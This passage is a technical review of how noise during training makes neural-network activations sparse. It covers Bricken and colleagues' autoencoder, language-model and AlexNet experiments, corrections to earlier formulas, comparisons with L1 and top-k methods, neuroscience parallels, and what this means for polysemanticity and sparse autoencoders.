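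Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, describe the same obstacle in transformers trained without added noise. They observe that training tends to reduce the slopes of the activation function at the units' pre-activations, but a small change in the parameters leaves a ReLU's slopes unchanged. They therefore replaced the ReLU with the JSReLU, which is ½((z + 1)² − 1) for positive z and zero otherwise. Its slope is z + 1 for positive z, so lowering an active unit's pre-activation reduces the slope, which drops from 1 to zero at the threshold. They tested the JSReLU together with two other changes, so the increase in sparsity they report can't be credited to it alone.

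Another of their experiments distinguishes zero slopes from zero activations. They gave a vision transformer activation functions with a flat section at a height other than zero. In most layers, at least 70% of the slopes became zero during training, although at least 70% of the activations did not. The randomness came from the choice of training examples in each batch, not from noise added to the input, but the result still fits the Jacobian penalty, which penalises units that respond to changes in their input. With a ReLU, these are the active units, but with other activation functions they may not be.

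Camuto and colleagues found that the Jacobian penalty is larger than all the terms their approximation omits. They measured this at several noise levels in networks with 256 units per layer, at the start of training and during the first 100 steps. In a ReLU network, however, the Jacobian penalty can have no gradient with respect to a bias, leaving the omitted terms to provide all of it. Their theorem also assumes an infinitely differentiable loss, an assumption that the ReLU's corner violates.

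### Noise inside the hidden layer

The count-like penalty is specific to noise that passes through a ReLU. In *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014) added noise to the inputs, pre-activations and activations of autoencoders. Input noise also reaches the pre-activations and activations, so they could describe all three kinds by their effect on the activations. Small noise in a pre-activation reaches the output multiplied by the slope of the activation function.

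Noise added directly to the activations doesn't pass through the nonlinearity at all. If it has a mean of zero and is independent for each unit, and the decoder is linear, the averaged error contains exactly one extra term:

Σ ‖dⱼ‖² × (variance of the noise in unit j)

The margin term vanishes because the noise has no average effect, and the specialisation term vanishes because the noises are independent. Whether the remaining term encourages sparsity depends on how the variance relates to the activation.

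If the network has a single atom of length 1 whose inner product with the input is z, and can choose any activation h, it minimises (z − h)² plus the penalty. The table compares three kinds of noise. With dropout, training sets each activation to zero with probability ½ and doubles it otherwise, so the mean stays the same.

| Noise in the activation | Variance | Penalty | Best h for z = 1.5 | Best h for z = 0.4 |
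|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, fixed size | ν² | ν² | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Gaussian, variance equal to the activation | h | h | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dropout | h² | h² | 0.75 | 0.2 |

Noise of a fixed size gives the same penalty for every activation, so it can only shorten the atoms. Poole and colleagues describe this effect as weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Noise whose variance equals the activation gives an L1 penalty, which produces a soft threshold. Poole and colleagues note that cortical neurons have roughly this kind of noise, because the variance of their spike counts is close to the mean.

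Dropout gives a penalty proportional to the squared activation, h², which shrinks activations without setting any to zero. Poole and colleagues write its coefficient as p(1 − p), where p is the probability of keeping an activation. This is the variance when the kept activations are not scaled up. With scaling, the coefficient is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 in the table. Multiplying activations by Gaussian noise gives a penalty of the same form, because Camuto and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding noise whose variance is proportional to the squared activation.

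The network can also lower the L1-like penalty without becoming sparser, by scaling its activations up and its atoms down. If it doubles all its activations and halves its atoms, the penalty h‖d‖² halves, because the variance of the noise doubles but the smaller atoms pass only a quarter as much of it to the output. The penalty from noise of a fixed size falls to a quarter, and the dropout penalty doesn't change. Poole and colleagues used a sigmoid in the encoder, which limits this rescaling by keeping every activation below 1, but a ReLU has no such limit. Bricken and colleagues saw a network lower its penalty in a similar way when they added noise deeper inside it.

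With all three kinds of hidden noise, splitting one unit's contribution equally between two copies halves the penalty, because the noise is independent across units. Even the L1-like version therefore encourages a network to spread a feature over several units, whereas noise in the input doesn't.

For independent noise added to the pre-activations, the small-noise penalty on unit j is its squared slope times the noise variance times ‖dⱼ‖². With a ReLU, the total penalty is again a weighted count of active units. A sigmoid's slope is close to zero at both ends of its range, so the penalty is small for units that are fully on as well as for units that are off.

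Noise can also be in the labels. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) studies classifiers whose training labels are randomly replaced at each step with a fixed probability. It also finds that units are active less often. The three-term formula doesn't explain this result, because label noise affects the activations only by changing the weights.

### A correction to the input-noise formula

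Poole and colleagues also gave a formula for small noise in the input, and this one is wrong. For an autoencoder with tied weights, their penalty and the corrected one are:

2014 formula: σ⁴ Σ f′ⱼ² (wⱼ·wₖ)²

corrected formula: σ² Σ f′ⱼ f′ₖ (wⱼ·wₖ)²

Both sums run over all pairs of units, including each unit with itself, and f′ⱼ is the slope of the activation function for unit j. The corrected version is σ²‖J‖² written out for tied weights.

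Bricken and colleagues point to two signs of the mistake. The general formula multiplies a matrix with one row and column per hidden unit by a matrix with one row and column per input, which is impossible unless there are as many hidden units as inputs. It also squares the variance of the noise, which should appear unsquared because it already comes from squaring the noise. They say that the 2014 team confirmed the problem.

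The extra power of σ² makes the penalty ten times too small at the input variance of 0.1 that Poole and colleagues used in most of their experiments. The slopes matter too, because with a ReLU the 2014 formula penalises an active unit for its overlap with every other unit, including those that are off, while the corrected formula penalises only overlaps between units that are active together. Two units with similar weights therefore incur no extra penalty if they are never on for the same input, which leaves room for an overcomplete set of atoms. The 2014 paper's general conclusion that input noise favours units with little overlap still holds for units that are active together.

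## What networks trained with noise learn

The three terms that noise adds to the loss tend to push biases down, but the formula doesn't show how sparse a network will become in practice. Bricken and colleagues tested this on networks that were small even by the standards of 2023. Most had one hidden layer, and the language models had three blocks, a quarter as many as GPT-2 Small.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cars and frogs. The networks received either raw pixels (3,072 numbers per image) or embeddings (256 numbers per image, computed by another trained network). The embeddings are easier data and stand in for the activations that a layer deep inside a network would receive. Some results hold for only one of these two kinds of input.

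### A layer of 10,000 units

In the main experiment, an autoencoder with 10,000 ReLU units learned to rebuild clean embeddings from noisy ones. About half the units were active at the start. Similar networks trained without noise became fully dense, but training with noise reduced the share of active units, and stronger noise reduced it further. Three runs from different random weights gave almost identical results. No units were dead after 800 epochs (passes through the data).

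The drop came late with the strongest noise, which had a standard deviation of 10. Noise of that size makes the pre-activations large, while the biases start at zero and can change only slightly at each step, so the biases had little effect until the weights had shrunk. In a separate test at a standard deviation of 3, networks that started with smaller weights became sparse sooner.

The biases converged to nearly the same negative number, and the encoder weight vectors to nearly the same length. Every unit therefore had about the same threshold and amount of noise. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the 10,000 biases with a single shared one, performance and sparsity barely changed. The first round of ISTA also uses one threshold for all units, the penalty coefficient λ.

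As the noise increased, the number of active units varied less from batch to batch. Bricken and colleagues therefore compare the layer to a top-k layer, and the shared bias to the inhibitory neurons that keep most of their neighbours silent in a brain. The analogy is loose because the bias is fixed after training. For example, if the threshold is 1 and a unit's weights give 0.8 for some input, the unit is off, but doubling the input turns it on. A top-k layer would still activate k units, and inhibition that grew with the input could also keep the number of active units steady.

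The link between noise and sparsity held for layers of 100 to 100,000 units, for other image sets, and for noise with other distributions. The link depended more on the activation function. On raw pixels, noise made GELU layers sparser, though less so than ReLU layers. On the embeddings, GELU and sigmoid layers stayed fully dense by the 0.0001 cut-off, which is reason to doubt that the results carry over to language models with smooth functions such as SwiGLU.

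### Edge filters and centre-surround filters

In networks trained on raw pixels, the weights of many units formed recognisable patterns when the noise had a standard deviation between about 0.1 and 1.5. Some were short edges, like the atoms that Olshausen and Field learned from natural images. Others were centre-surround filters, which respond to a bright spot on a darker background or the reverse, as many cells in the retina do. Without noise, the weights looked random.

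The patterns became clearer with very long training. Bricken and colleagues compared the filters after 3,000, 9,000 and 19,000 epochs, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The longest run presented 950 million images, while Olshausen and Field used 400,000 patches to train their much smaller dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues judged the filters by eye and acknowledge that they did not compare them quantitatively with real neurons. They mainly displayed the units most active for a chosen photograph, so the pictures don't show what share of the 10,000 units had such filters. Simple measures of similarity between weight vectors did not show the expected specialisation. The localised filters were less orthogonal to one another than the random weights of the network trained without noise.

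A different measurement did agree with the theory. Bricken and colleagues added 100 noise patterns to each of several test images and measured how strongly the resulting disturbances in different units varied together. This shared variation was smaller in networks trained with more noise. But this doesn't show that the units became more specialised, because the shared variation would also fall if the filters stayed the same and fewer units were active. Noise barely changes the output of a unit that is well below its threshold.

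Karklin and Simoncelli (2011), in *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, had already found that noise changes the shape of the best filters. In their model, each of 100 neurons applies a filter to a noisy 16-by-16-pixel patch and passes the result through an increasing function, and then more noise is added to its output. They trained the filters and functions to maximise

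information about the image − λ × mean firing, summed over the neurons

With little noise, the filters were localised and oriented. With noise at levels the researchers considered realistic for the retina, the filters became centre-surround, and each neuron's response function was flat at zero up to a sharp threshold. Of these neurons, 41 preferred a bright centre and 59 preferred a dark one, an imbalance similar to the retina's. When the noise was high, filters learned with little noise transmitted about 10 fewer bits per image than filters learned with high noise at the same firing rate, and they needed about 50% more spikes to transmit the same amount.

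If every pixel has independent noise of the same size, the noise in a unit's response depends only on the length of its weight vector, not on how many pixels the weights cover. This casts doubt on Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that centre-surround filters appear because they cover less of the image and are therefore less sensitive to noise. If they were right, less input noise should lead to larger filters, but in Karklin and Simoncelli's model it led to smaller ones.

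Karklin and Simoncelli's model also doesn't show that noise makes neurons fire less, because they set the amount of activity themselves by adjusting λ until each neuron fired one spike per image on average. The noise determined the shape of the filters and the thresholds.

### Removing the noise

Noise harms a network's output, so a network that needed noise to stay sparse would be awkward to use. Bricken and colleagues therefore reduced the noise to zero over another 800 epochs after training their networks with it. The autoencoders stayed about as sparse as before and performed no worse on clean data. Networks trained without noise from the start became dense, so training on clean data can end in either a sparse or a dense network, depending on whether the network was first trained with noise.

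Noise had less effect on classifiers. With one hidden layer, 66% of units were active after training without noise, 55% with noise of 0.1, and 45% with noise of 0.3. Accuracy on held-out images was 93.4% without noise and 94.3% at both noise levels. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a classifier can work with denser codes because it only has to separate ten classes, whereas an autoencoder has to preserve the whole input.

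Removing strong noise also killed some units, starting at a standard deviation of 0.8 for autoencoders and 3 for classifiers. These dead units account for only part of the remaining sparsity.

### Noise compared with L1 and top-k

Bricken and colleagues compared the three methods on raw pixels, using networks of 10,000 units trained for 2,000 epochs with the Adam optimiser. They removed the noise between epochs 1,000 and 1,500 so that they could judge all the networks on clean images.

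| | Noise | L1 penalty | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range tested | Standard deviation 0.05 to 10 | Coefficient 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ | k from 3 to 3,000 |
| Filters | Edges and centre-surround | Edges and textures | Nearly uniform weights, or copies of training images |
| Dead units | More in sparser networks | More in sparser networks | More in sparser networks, and the main source of sparsity |

With all three methods, sparser networks had a higher reconstruction error on new images. Noise differed from L1 mainly in the filters it produced and in how units became inactive. Noise-trained units were usually off because of their negative biases. Bricken and colleagues report that most units trained with the L1 penalty died because their weights became negative. Activity among the surviving L1 units was still sparse.

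The top-k networks were weaker than they could have been. A few units had very large weights and were always among the k most active, so other units rarely became active. Bricken and colleagues had found in earlier work that fixing the length of the weights prevents this, but they didn't do so here. They did fix the lengths for the L1 networks, which otherwise learned no edge-like filters, while the networks trained with noise learned them without this constraint.

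The comparison of dead units is also specific to this setup. Their number depends on the optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and reducing the noise to zero caused some units to die. Bricken and colleagues caution against reading much into the counts, and suggest that changing the noise or k more gradually might have kept some units active.

### A three-block language model

The strongest evidence beyond single-layer networks comes from small transformers built like GPT-2 and trained on Wikipedia articles. Bricken and colleagues added noise before every feed-forward layer for the first 200,000 training steps, then trained without it up to step 1.7 million. The table shows the share of active units in each of the three feed-forward layers at the end of training.

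| Noise | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Validation loss | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 18.4% | 29.6% | 3.048 | 43.7% |
| 0.8 | 15.5% | 5.6% | 18.6% | 3.002 | 44.2% |
| 3.0 | 5.8% | 2.2% | 13.7% | 3.011 | 44.0% |
| 8.0 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.5% | 3.134 | 42.0% |

At a noise level of 3, the first layer was about three times as sparse as without noise, and the second was more than eight times as sparse. The third was a little over twice as sparse, although the paper describes it as about three times. Accuracy on held-out text was no lower, and no units were dead. The sparsity also lasted through 1.5 million steps without noise, a much longer test than the one for the autoencoders.

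At a noise level of 8, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. The increase in loss means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 8%. The small gains at lower noise levels may be due to chance, since Bricken and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs for this model.

### AlexNet and noise in deeper layers

Noise did much more harm to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, followed by three ordinary layers. Bricken and colleagues added noise to the pixels for 1,000 epochs, reduced it to zero over the next 500, and trained for 2,000 more without noise. The networks then classified their training images perfectly but did badly on new ones:

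| Noise | Validation accuracy with Adam | Validation accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 57.5% |
| 1.5 | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| 3.0 | 59.7% | 56.8% |
| 5.0 | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| 10.0 | 64.8% | 62.5% |

With Adam, even the weakest noise lowered performance by 20 percentage points, and 2,000 epochs of training without noise didn't restore it. The gap remained with SGD, which left no dead units, and with a version of Adam that doesn't update inactive units, so the many units that died under Adam were probably not the only cause. Changing how the network pools neighbouring values didn't help either.

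Bricken and colleagues suspect that the convolutional layers are responsible but did not establish why. When they added the noise after those layers instead, accuracy was between 70% and 76%, still well below 82%. Accuracy was lowest at a noise level of 1.5 and improved somewhat with stronger noise, possibly because very strong noise hides so much of the image that the network learns little from it and has less to unlearn later.

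Earlier layers can also drown out noise added inside a network by making their outputs larger. When Bricken and colleagues added noise before the second or third layer of a three-layer network, the weights and biases before that point became very large. If activations grow from 1 to 100 while the noise keeps a standard deviation of 1, the noise falls from 100% of the signal to 1%, and the network gains little from sparsity. Adding noise after the convolutional layers of AlexNet also made those layers more active. Transformers rescale their activations just before each feed-forward layer, which could stop earlier layers from drowning out noise added after the rescaling.

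### Optimisers that kill units or keep them active

The optimiser affected whether networks became sparse and whether their units survived. In the run described in the first section, Adam eventually killed 92% of the units in an autoencoder trained on embeddings. Adam updates each weight using a running average of past gradients, so it can keep changing a unit that is no longer active. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this slowly kills the units that are active least often. Larger batches killed fewer units, because each unit was more likely to activate on at least one input in the batch. Fewer units died in networks trained on raw pixels than in those trained on embeddings.

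Losing units didn't raise the error, so the remaining 80 were enough for that task. In a three-layer classifier, however, units began dying early, and with Adam they accounted for almost all of the sparsity in the later layers. Networks trained with SGD were almost as sparse but had dead units only in the last layer. Accuracy was between 91.5% and 92.8% in every case, too similar to show which networks had lost units.

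SGD also sometimes failed to produce sparsity. Bricken and colleagues trained 1,000-unit autoencoders on 5,000 noisy embeddings, the same kind of data as in the main experiment, and varied the batch size and learning rate. With large batches or low learning rates, about half the units stayed active and the biases barely moved from zero. These dense networks reached the same training loss as the sparse ones, so sparsity was not the only way to handle the noise in these data.

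Bricken and colleagues propose that the noise cancels out because averaging over a large batch, or over many small steps, removes the random error that each noisy input adds to the gradient. But the three noise terms are themselves averages over the noise, so a larger batch should estimate their gradient more accurately, not remove it. Averaging removes only the random variation around that gradient.

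A more likely explanation is that, on the embeddings, the averaged loss has dense and sparse solutions of similar quality, and random variation in the gradient affects which one training reaches. As the single-unit example showed, a negative bias helps less when features are common, and a network may then handle noise about as well by shrinking all its activations. On raw pixels, the sparse solution had a lower loss, and SGD reached it even with all 50,000 images in one batch and a low learning rate, so the averaged terms seem to be enough to produce sparsity there.

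### Noise in the labels and in the gradient

Other researchers found that randomness can make networks sparser without noise in the input. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* used random labels, and *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) used only the randomness of ordinary training.

| Source of randomness | Network and task | Active share without it | Active share with it |
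|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels replaced at random | 240 hidden units, artificial task | 40% | 20% |
| 10% of labels replaced at random | 600 hidden units, handwritten digits | 25% | 6% |
| Label smoothing of 10% | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 46.9% | 27.5% |
| Large instead of small training steps | DenseNet-100, image classification | 50–60% | 10–20% |

The artificial task was to decide whether a point lay on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube or of a slightly smaller one. A network can solve it with few active units. Random labels reduced the test error from 49% to 21%, probably because the network had only 240 training examples and otherwise fitted them without learning the rule.

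The label-noise paper explains the sparsity by proving that, for certain losses and networks, a small training step on a misclassified example shrinks the weights of every layer. When all the labels are random, networks with biases also see those biases keep falling until almost no input activates any unit. Sparsity and unit death may therefore be the same process at different strengths. The paper reports the average number of active units, which doesn't distinguish them. On the handwritten digits, though, most units in the noise-trained network responded mainly to one digit, so at least those units weren't dead.

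Label smoothing trains the network on the average of the labels that random replacement would give, for example 91% "cat" and 1% for each of the nine other classes. It also made networks sparser, though less so than random labels did. Part of the effect therefore remains when the randomness is averaged out, as it does for input noise on raw pixels.

Ordinary SGD contains a similar kind of label noise. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, for the squared error, a step on one randomly chosen example equals a step on the whole dataset with random errors added to the labels. These errors are larger when the loss is higher. Large steps make the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, which keeps the loss from falling and so keeps the noise strong. Reducing the step size later lets the network fit the data.

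They conjecture that this noise reduces the rates at which the outputs change with the weights. For a ReLU unit, the rate is zero for every training example that leaves the unit off, so units active for fewer examples have lower rates. Reducing these rates resembles the Jacobian penalty for input noise, with weights in place of inputs. A proof exists only for a very simple kind of linear network. In that network, large steps alone did not lead to the sparsest solution when training used the whole dataset at once.

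The percentages for large steps aren't directly comparable with the others in the table. Andriushchenko and colleagues counted units as one if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95, so a layer can score low even when most of its units are active, if many of them are near-copies of each other.

### Larger models

No one appears to have directly replicated the 2023 experiments on a larger model. The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues in 2026, who trained larger vision and language transformers without adding noise to the data. They object that the noise in the 2023 paper was added by hand, so it can't explain why ordinary networks become sparse. They attribute sparsity to the randomness of SGD, which tends to move networks towards flat minima, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss.

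For a ReLU layer, they derive an equation of this form:

share of active units = flatness measure / (squared size of inputs × squared size of gradients)

The flatness measure is lower for flatter minima. The equation holds at every stage of training, so it doesn't by itself explain why the share falls. In their measurements, the denominator grew faster than the flatness measure, and they say the theoretical reason remains unknown.

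They also made three changes meant to lower the ratio. They added a separately trained bias vector to each token, which strengthens the random variation reaching the feed-forward layers, used the JSReLU, and set a minimum on the scaling applied to the layers' inputs. Together these changes reduced the active share on test data from 8.7% to 5.5% in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. In T5 the share fell from 29.9% to 18.0%, and the loss improved slightly. Since the changes were made together, these results support the role of gradient noise only indirectly. The T5 baseline was also far denser than the 2.7% Li and colleagues had reported, so the details of training matter a great deal.

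Penalising activity directly can make an existing model sparser. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* describes one such method, DEFT, which adds a penalty on activation density while fine-tuning a transformer, typically with little loss of accuracy.

### Noise and energy as explanations of sparse firing

Bricken and colleagues suggest in their paper that noise matters more than energy for sparse firing in brains. A summary on a co-author's website makes a weaker claim, describing noise as an "alternative complementary answer". Their experiments show that noise can be sufficient, since an artificial network trained with noise and no energy cost became sparse and developed filters resembling those of visual neurons. This undermines the argument that sparse firing must result from saving energy, but it doesn't show which cause was more important in evolution.

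Recordings from the retina support part of the account. Pitkow and Meister (2012), in *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells*, found that a steep response threshold made coding by noisy spike trains more efficient. They also found that most of the reduction in redundancy came from nonlinear processing rather than from the centre-surround filters. Noise is therefore a good reason for a neuron to have a high threshold, as it is for a ReLU unit to have a negative bias. However, this gain in efficiency doesn't rule out energy as a cause, because efficiency includes sending more information per spike.

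The filters also match the brain less closely than they seem to. The noise-trained autoencoder had both edge and centre-surround filters in the same layer, whereas centre-surround cells are typical of the retina and edge detectors are typical of the visual cortex. Karklin and Simoncelli explicitly declined to treat the oriented filters from their low-noise model as a prediction about the cortex, which receives signals that earlier stages have made noisy and nonlinear.

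The effect of noise also depends on where it arises. Photons arrive at random, so the light reaching the eye is already noisy, and adding noise to pixels is a reasonable model of this. But much of the noise in a brain arises in the neurons and synapses. Artificial networks escaped such internal noise by making their activations larger, which neurons can do only to a limited extent because they have a maximum firing rate and every spike uses energy. The need to save energy may therefore be one of the conditions under which internal noise leads to sparse firing at all. Noise and energy use would then not be strict alternatives as explanations of sparsity, and Karklin and Simoncelli's model needs both to obtain its thresholds at a realistic firing rate.

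Noise does not always favour sparsity. Bricken and colleagues point out that it has the opposite effect in models of associative memory. Such a model can retrieve the one stored pattern closest to a nearly clean cue, but when the cue is very noisy, the closest pattern may be the wrong one, and it is better to activate many patterns and average them. They attribute the difference to each unit storing a whole pattern in a memory model, but a part that many images share in the autoencoder. If they are right, the noise explanation applies more readily to sensory areas than to areas that store memories.

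Evidence that sparse codes and resistance to noise occur together doesn't show whether noise causes the sparsity. *Manifold Transform by Recurrent Cortical Circuit Enhances Robust Encoding of Familiar Stimuli* (2024) repeatedly presented a model of a cortical circuit with the same ten images, some with up to half of their pixels corrupted. The model's codes for familiar images became sparser, and its responses to noisy versions moved closer to its responses to the clean originals. Both changes followed from the same training, so either could be a by-product of the other. A better test would keep the energy each spike uses the same and vary only the noise during learning. If noise causes sparsity, sensory neurons that develop with noisier input should fire more sparsely, whereas the energy used by spikes alone gives no reason to expect a difference.

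## What noise adds to sparsity penalties and sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and training with noise can all produce a layer with few active units. They differ in what they make sparse and in how much control a researcher has over the result.

| | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes sparse | A code for the data | A description of another network's activations | The network's own hidden layer |
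| What sets the number of active units | λ, or a limit on the number of atoms | λ, k or a target L0 | The noise, the data and the optimiser together |
| What stops the weights from evading the pressure | Atoms of fixed length | Atoms of fixed length | The noise itself, if it enters at the input |
| What theory guarantees | The sparsest code, if it has few atoms and they overlap little | Recovery of features, under strong assumptions | A formula for the average loss, but not where training ends |

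Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on any model whose activations they can record, and doing so leaves the model unchanged. Noise has to be present while the network learns, and it changes the network itself. It can't help anyone understand a model that has already been trained, but it might produce one that is easier to understand.

Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in noise because the designer doesn't have to choose the number of active units, whereas a top-k layer needs a value for k and has to approach it gradually. But the designer still has to choose the noise level, and the resulting sparsity is hard to predict. In their small language model, the same noise level left very different shares of units active in the three layers, which is useful if the layers need different numbers of units. A top-k layer is simpler for a designer who wants exactly 5% of its units active.

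Rescaling the weights can often lower a sparsity penalty without making the code sparser, so sparse coding fixes the length of the atoms. Even without that constraint, the L1 networks in the 2023 experiments still became sparser. Input noise needs no such constraint, because rescaling a unit's weights doesn't reduce the error the noise causes. Noise added deeper in a network loses this advantage, because earlier layers can scale up their outputs until the noise has little effect.

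*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a proof of feature recovery for sparse autoencoders. One step relies on random starting weights to give every feature a latent aligned with it and no other feature. That step assumes at least n² latents for n features, or a million for 1,000 features. Bricken and colleagues' formula for noise needs no such assumption, but it describes only the loss. The dense networks that SGD found on noisy embeddings show that a network can reach a good solution without becoming sparse.

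### A threshold without a search

After training with noise, the 10,000 units of the main autoencoder had nearly identical negative biases, and a single shared bias worked about as well. Bricken and colleagues relate this bias to the λ of classical sparse coding. They assume the atoms are orthogonal, so the best non-negative coefficient for atom dᵢ is ReLU(dᵢ·x − λ). A noise-trained unit with shared bias b computes ReLU(wᵢ·x + b), which is the same formula if the weights equal the atoms and b = −λ.

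Their network couldn't satisfy the assumption because it had 10,000 units but only 256 inputs, and at most 256 directions in the input space can be orthogonal. Even in the best arrangement of 10,000 directions, some pair has an inner product of at least 0.06 in absolute value. The thresholds therefore have to suppress false responses to other units' atoms as well as noise.

The two numbers can differ even for a single atom, where there is no overlap. Classical sparse coding finds the most probable coefficient, while training with noise minimises the average squared error, so its ideal output is the average coefficient given the input. If the coefficient can't be negative, its distribution is cut off at zero, which makes its average higher than its most probable value. The best threshold for a noise-trained unit is therefore lower than λ.

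Suppose the coefficient follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.3, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the unit's weights and atom both equal the true atom. The classical formula gives λ = 0.3²/0.3 = 0.3. The bias with the lowest average squared error is −0.15, half that magnitude. So the shared bias has the same function as λ, but one can't infer the value of λ from it.

Noise explains why a layer should have a threshold, and it limits the weights without an extra rule. It doesn't add a search among competing explanations of the input. The specialisation term makes conflicts between overlapping atoms less common, but when one occurs, each unit in a noise-trained layer still responds based only on its own weights and bias.

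### Sparse units with several meanings

A network whose units were sparse and each had one meaning could be read without a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic's researchers tried to train such a network before they turned to autoencoders. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that they trained models with increasingly sparse activations, down to a single active unit. This removed superposition, but individual units still responded to unrelated features.

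Their explanation is that polysemantic units can lower the loss. Suppose the next token is A, B, C or D with equal probability, and a different feature of the text indicates each one. The model has a single unit, which can only be on or off. If the unit responds only to the feature for A, the model predicts A with certainty when the unit is on, but three tokens are equally likely when it is off. The average cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit responds to the features for both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic unit gives better predictions, although there is no superposition in a layer with one active unit.

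An earlier Anthropic experiment had also shown the limits of designing a network to be sparse. It used an activation function called the softmax linear unit (SoLU), in which the largest pre-activations suppress the smaller ones. In blinded tests, the share of units that a person could quickly interpret rose from 35% to 60%. However, the models needed an extra normalisation step to perform as well as ordinary ones. This step can scale small activations back up, and the researchers suspected that some features had moved into those small values, where they were even harder to find.

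In other toy models from 2022, networks with the same loss could differ greatly in how many of their units had a single meaning, and those with more such units had moderately negative biases. Noise also makes biases negative.

Cross-entropy favours polysemantic units, but squared error need not, as *Towards Monosemanticity* also points out. Suppose the loss in the four-token example is instead the squared distance between the model's output and a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. A unit for A alone and a unit for A and B then both give an average error of 0.5.

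Noise would break this tie in favor of the unit for A alone. Let the four features be orthogonal input directions of length 1, and let the unit be a ReLU with the shortest weights that still separate the two groups of tokens. Weak noise of variance σ² then adds about σ² to the error whenever the unit is on, and almost nothing when the unit is a little below its threshold. The unit for A alone is on a quarter of the time, so noise adds about σ²/4 to its average error. The unit for A and B is on half the time, so noise adds about σ²/2. With cross-entropy, the noise would first have to outweigh the polysemantic unit's advantage of 0.13.

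This gives some support to Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that noise could be another way to remove polysemanticity. They based the suggestion on the change from edge to centre-surround filters and did not test it. They report the sparsity and performance of their language models, but not what the units responded to. The later paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, is more sceptical of sparse architectures, and Bricken reprinted both papers in his thesis.

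The example also has only one unit, so it doesn't show a more basic limit. Noise doesn't add units, so if a layer has more features than units, the features can't each have their own. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) examines how sharing units can lower the loss even when the features are independent.

### Shared units that arise by accident

Units can also become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, trace this to the random weights at the start of training. Two features can by chance have the same best-matching unit, and training then strengthens the overlap. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, about five pairs would share a unit. With n² units for n features, the expected number of such pairs falls to about one half, which fits the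 width assumed in the recovery proof above.

Sparsity can preserve this kind of accidental polysemanticity whether it is induced by a penalty or by noise, according to the account of Lecomte and colleagues' results in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). This is probably because moving a feature to another unit requires both units to be active for a while, which gives a higher loss than keeping the feature where it is. According to the same survey, a unit with several meanings is not in itself evidence of superposition, because the layer may have had enough units to give each feature its own.

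So noise could reduce polysemanticity in some networks and preserve it in others. A direct test would train the same language model with and without noise and compare the meanings of its units at a similar loss. The answer might depend on how one defines a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use:

- the unit is active on a coherent set of inputs
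- it reliably detects one concept
- a short description covers its behaviour
- it has one causal role in the network
- it can't be split into smaller parts

A unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, sparsity might make a unit easier to describe just because the description has fewer inputs to cover. The unit in the four-token example is easy to describe as "A or B", but it doesn't reliably detect either one.

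Sparse autoencoders would still be useful even if noise made every feed-forward unit monosemantic. Researchers often train them on the residual stream, which doesn't pass through a threshold, so the mechanism that makes ReLU units sparse doesn't apply to it.

### Noise added to the latents

Researchers have also put noise inside the sparse coder, mostly by building on the variational autoencoder. Its encoder gives each latent a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, draws a random value from it, and passes that value to the decoder. The loss includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalty, which grows as the Gaussian moves away from a fixed prior distribution.

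The noise in a variational autoencoder doesn't make its code sparse by itself. Bricken and colleagues compare the KL penalty with their own three terms, for margin, specialisation and sparsity. They find that the penalty contains terms similar to the first two but no sparsity term. They expect a sparsity term to appear only when the latents are rectified, which is rare in variational autoencoders.

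Sparsity therefore needs another source. The sparse-coding variational autoencoder, which Barello, Charles and Pillow proposed in 2018, uses the prior. It replaces the usual Gaussian prior with a distribution that has a sharper peak and heavier tails, such as the Laplace, and uses a linear decoder with more latents than pixels. This is Olshausen and Field's model with a trained encoder in place of the search for the best code. Because the encoder returns a distribution over codes and not only the best one, training can also account for uncertainty about the code.

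In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) examined a variational sparse autoencoder that uses a top-k step to make its latents sparse. They hoped that noise would lead to more general features. Noise of variance σ² limits the information in one latent to about ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats, where Var(μ) is the variance of the latent's mean across tokens. If the two variances are equal, the limit is half a bit. An autoencoder with so little capacity would have to lose some distinctions, and Baker and Li expected those between nearly identical latents to go first.

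The public implementations they examined couldn't test this idea because their defaults fix σ at 1 and draw no random values. The KL penalty then reduces to ½‖μ‖², so the model is an ordinary top-k autoencoder with a penalty on squared activations. If anything, this penalty favours duplicate latents, not general features, because one latent with a coefficient of c incurs twice the total penalty of two identical latents with c/2 each.

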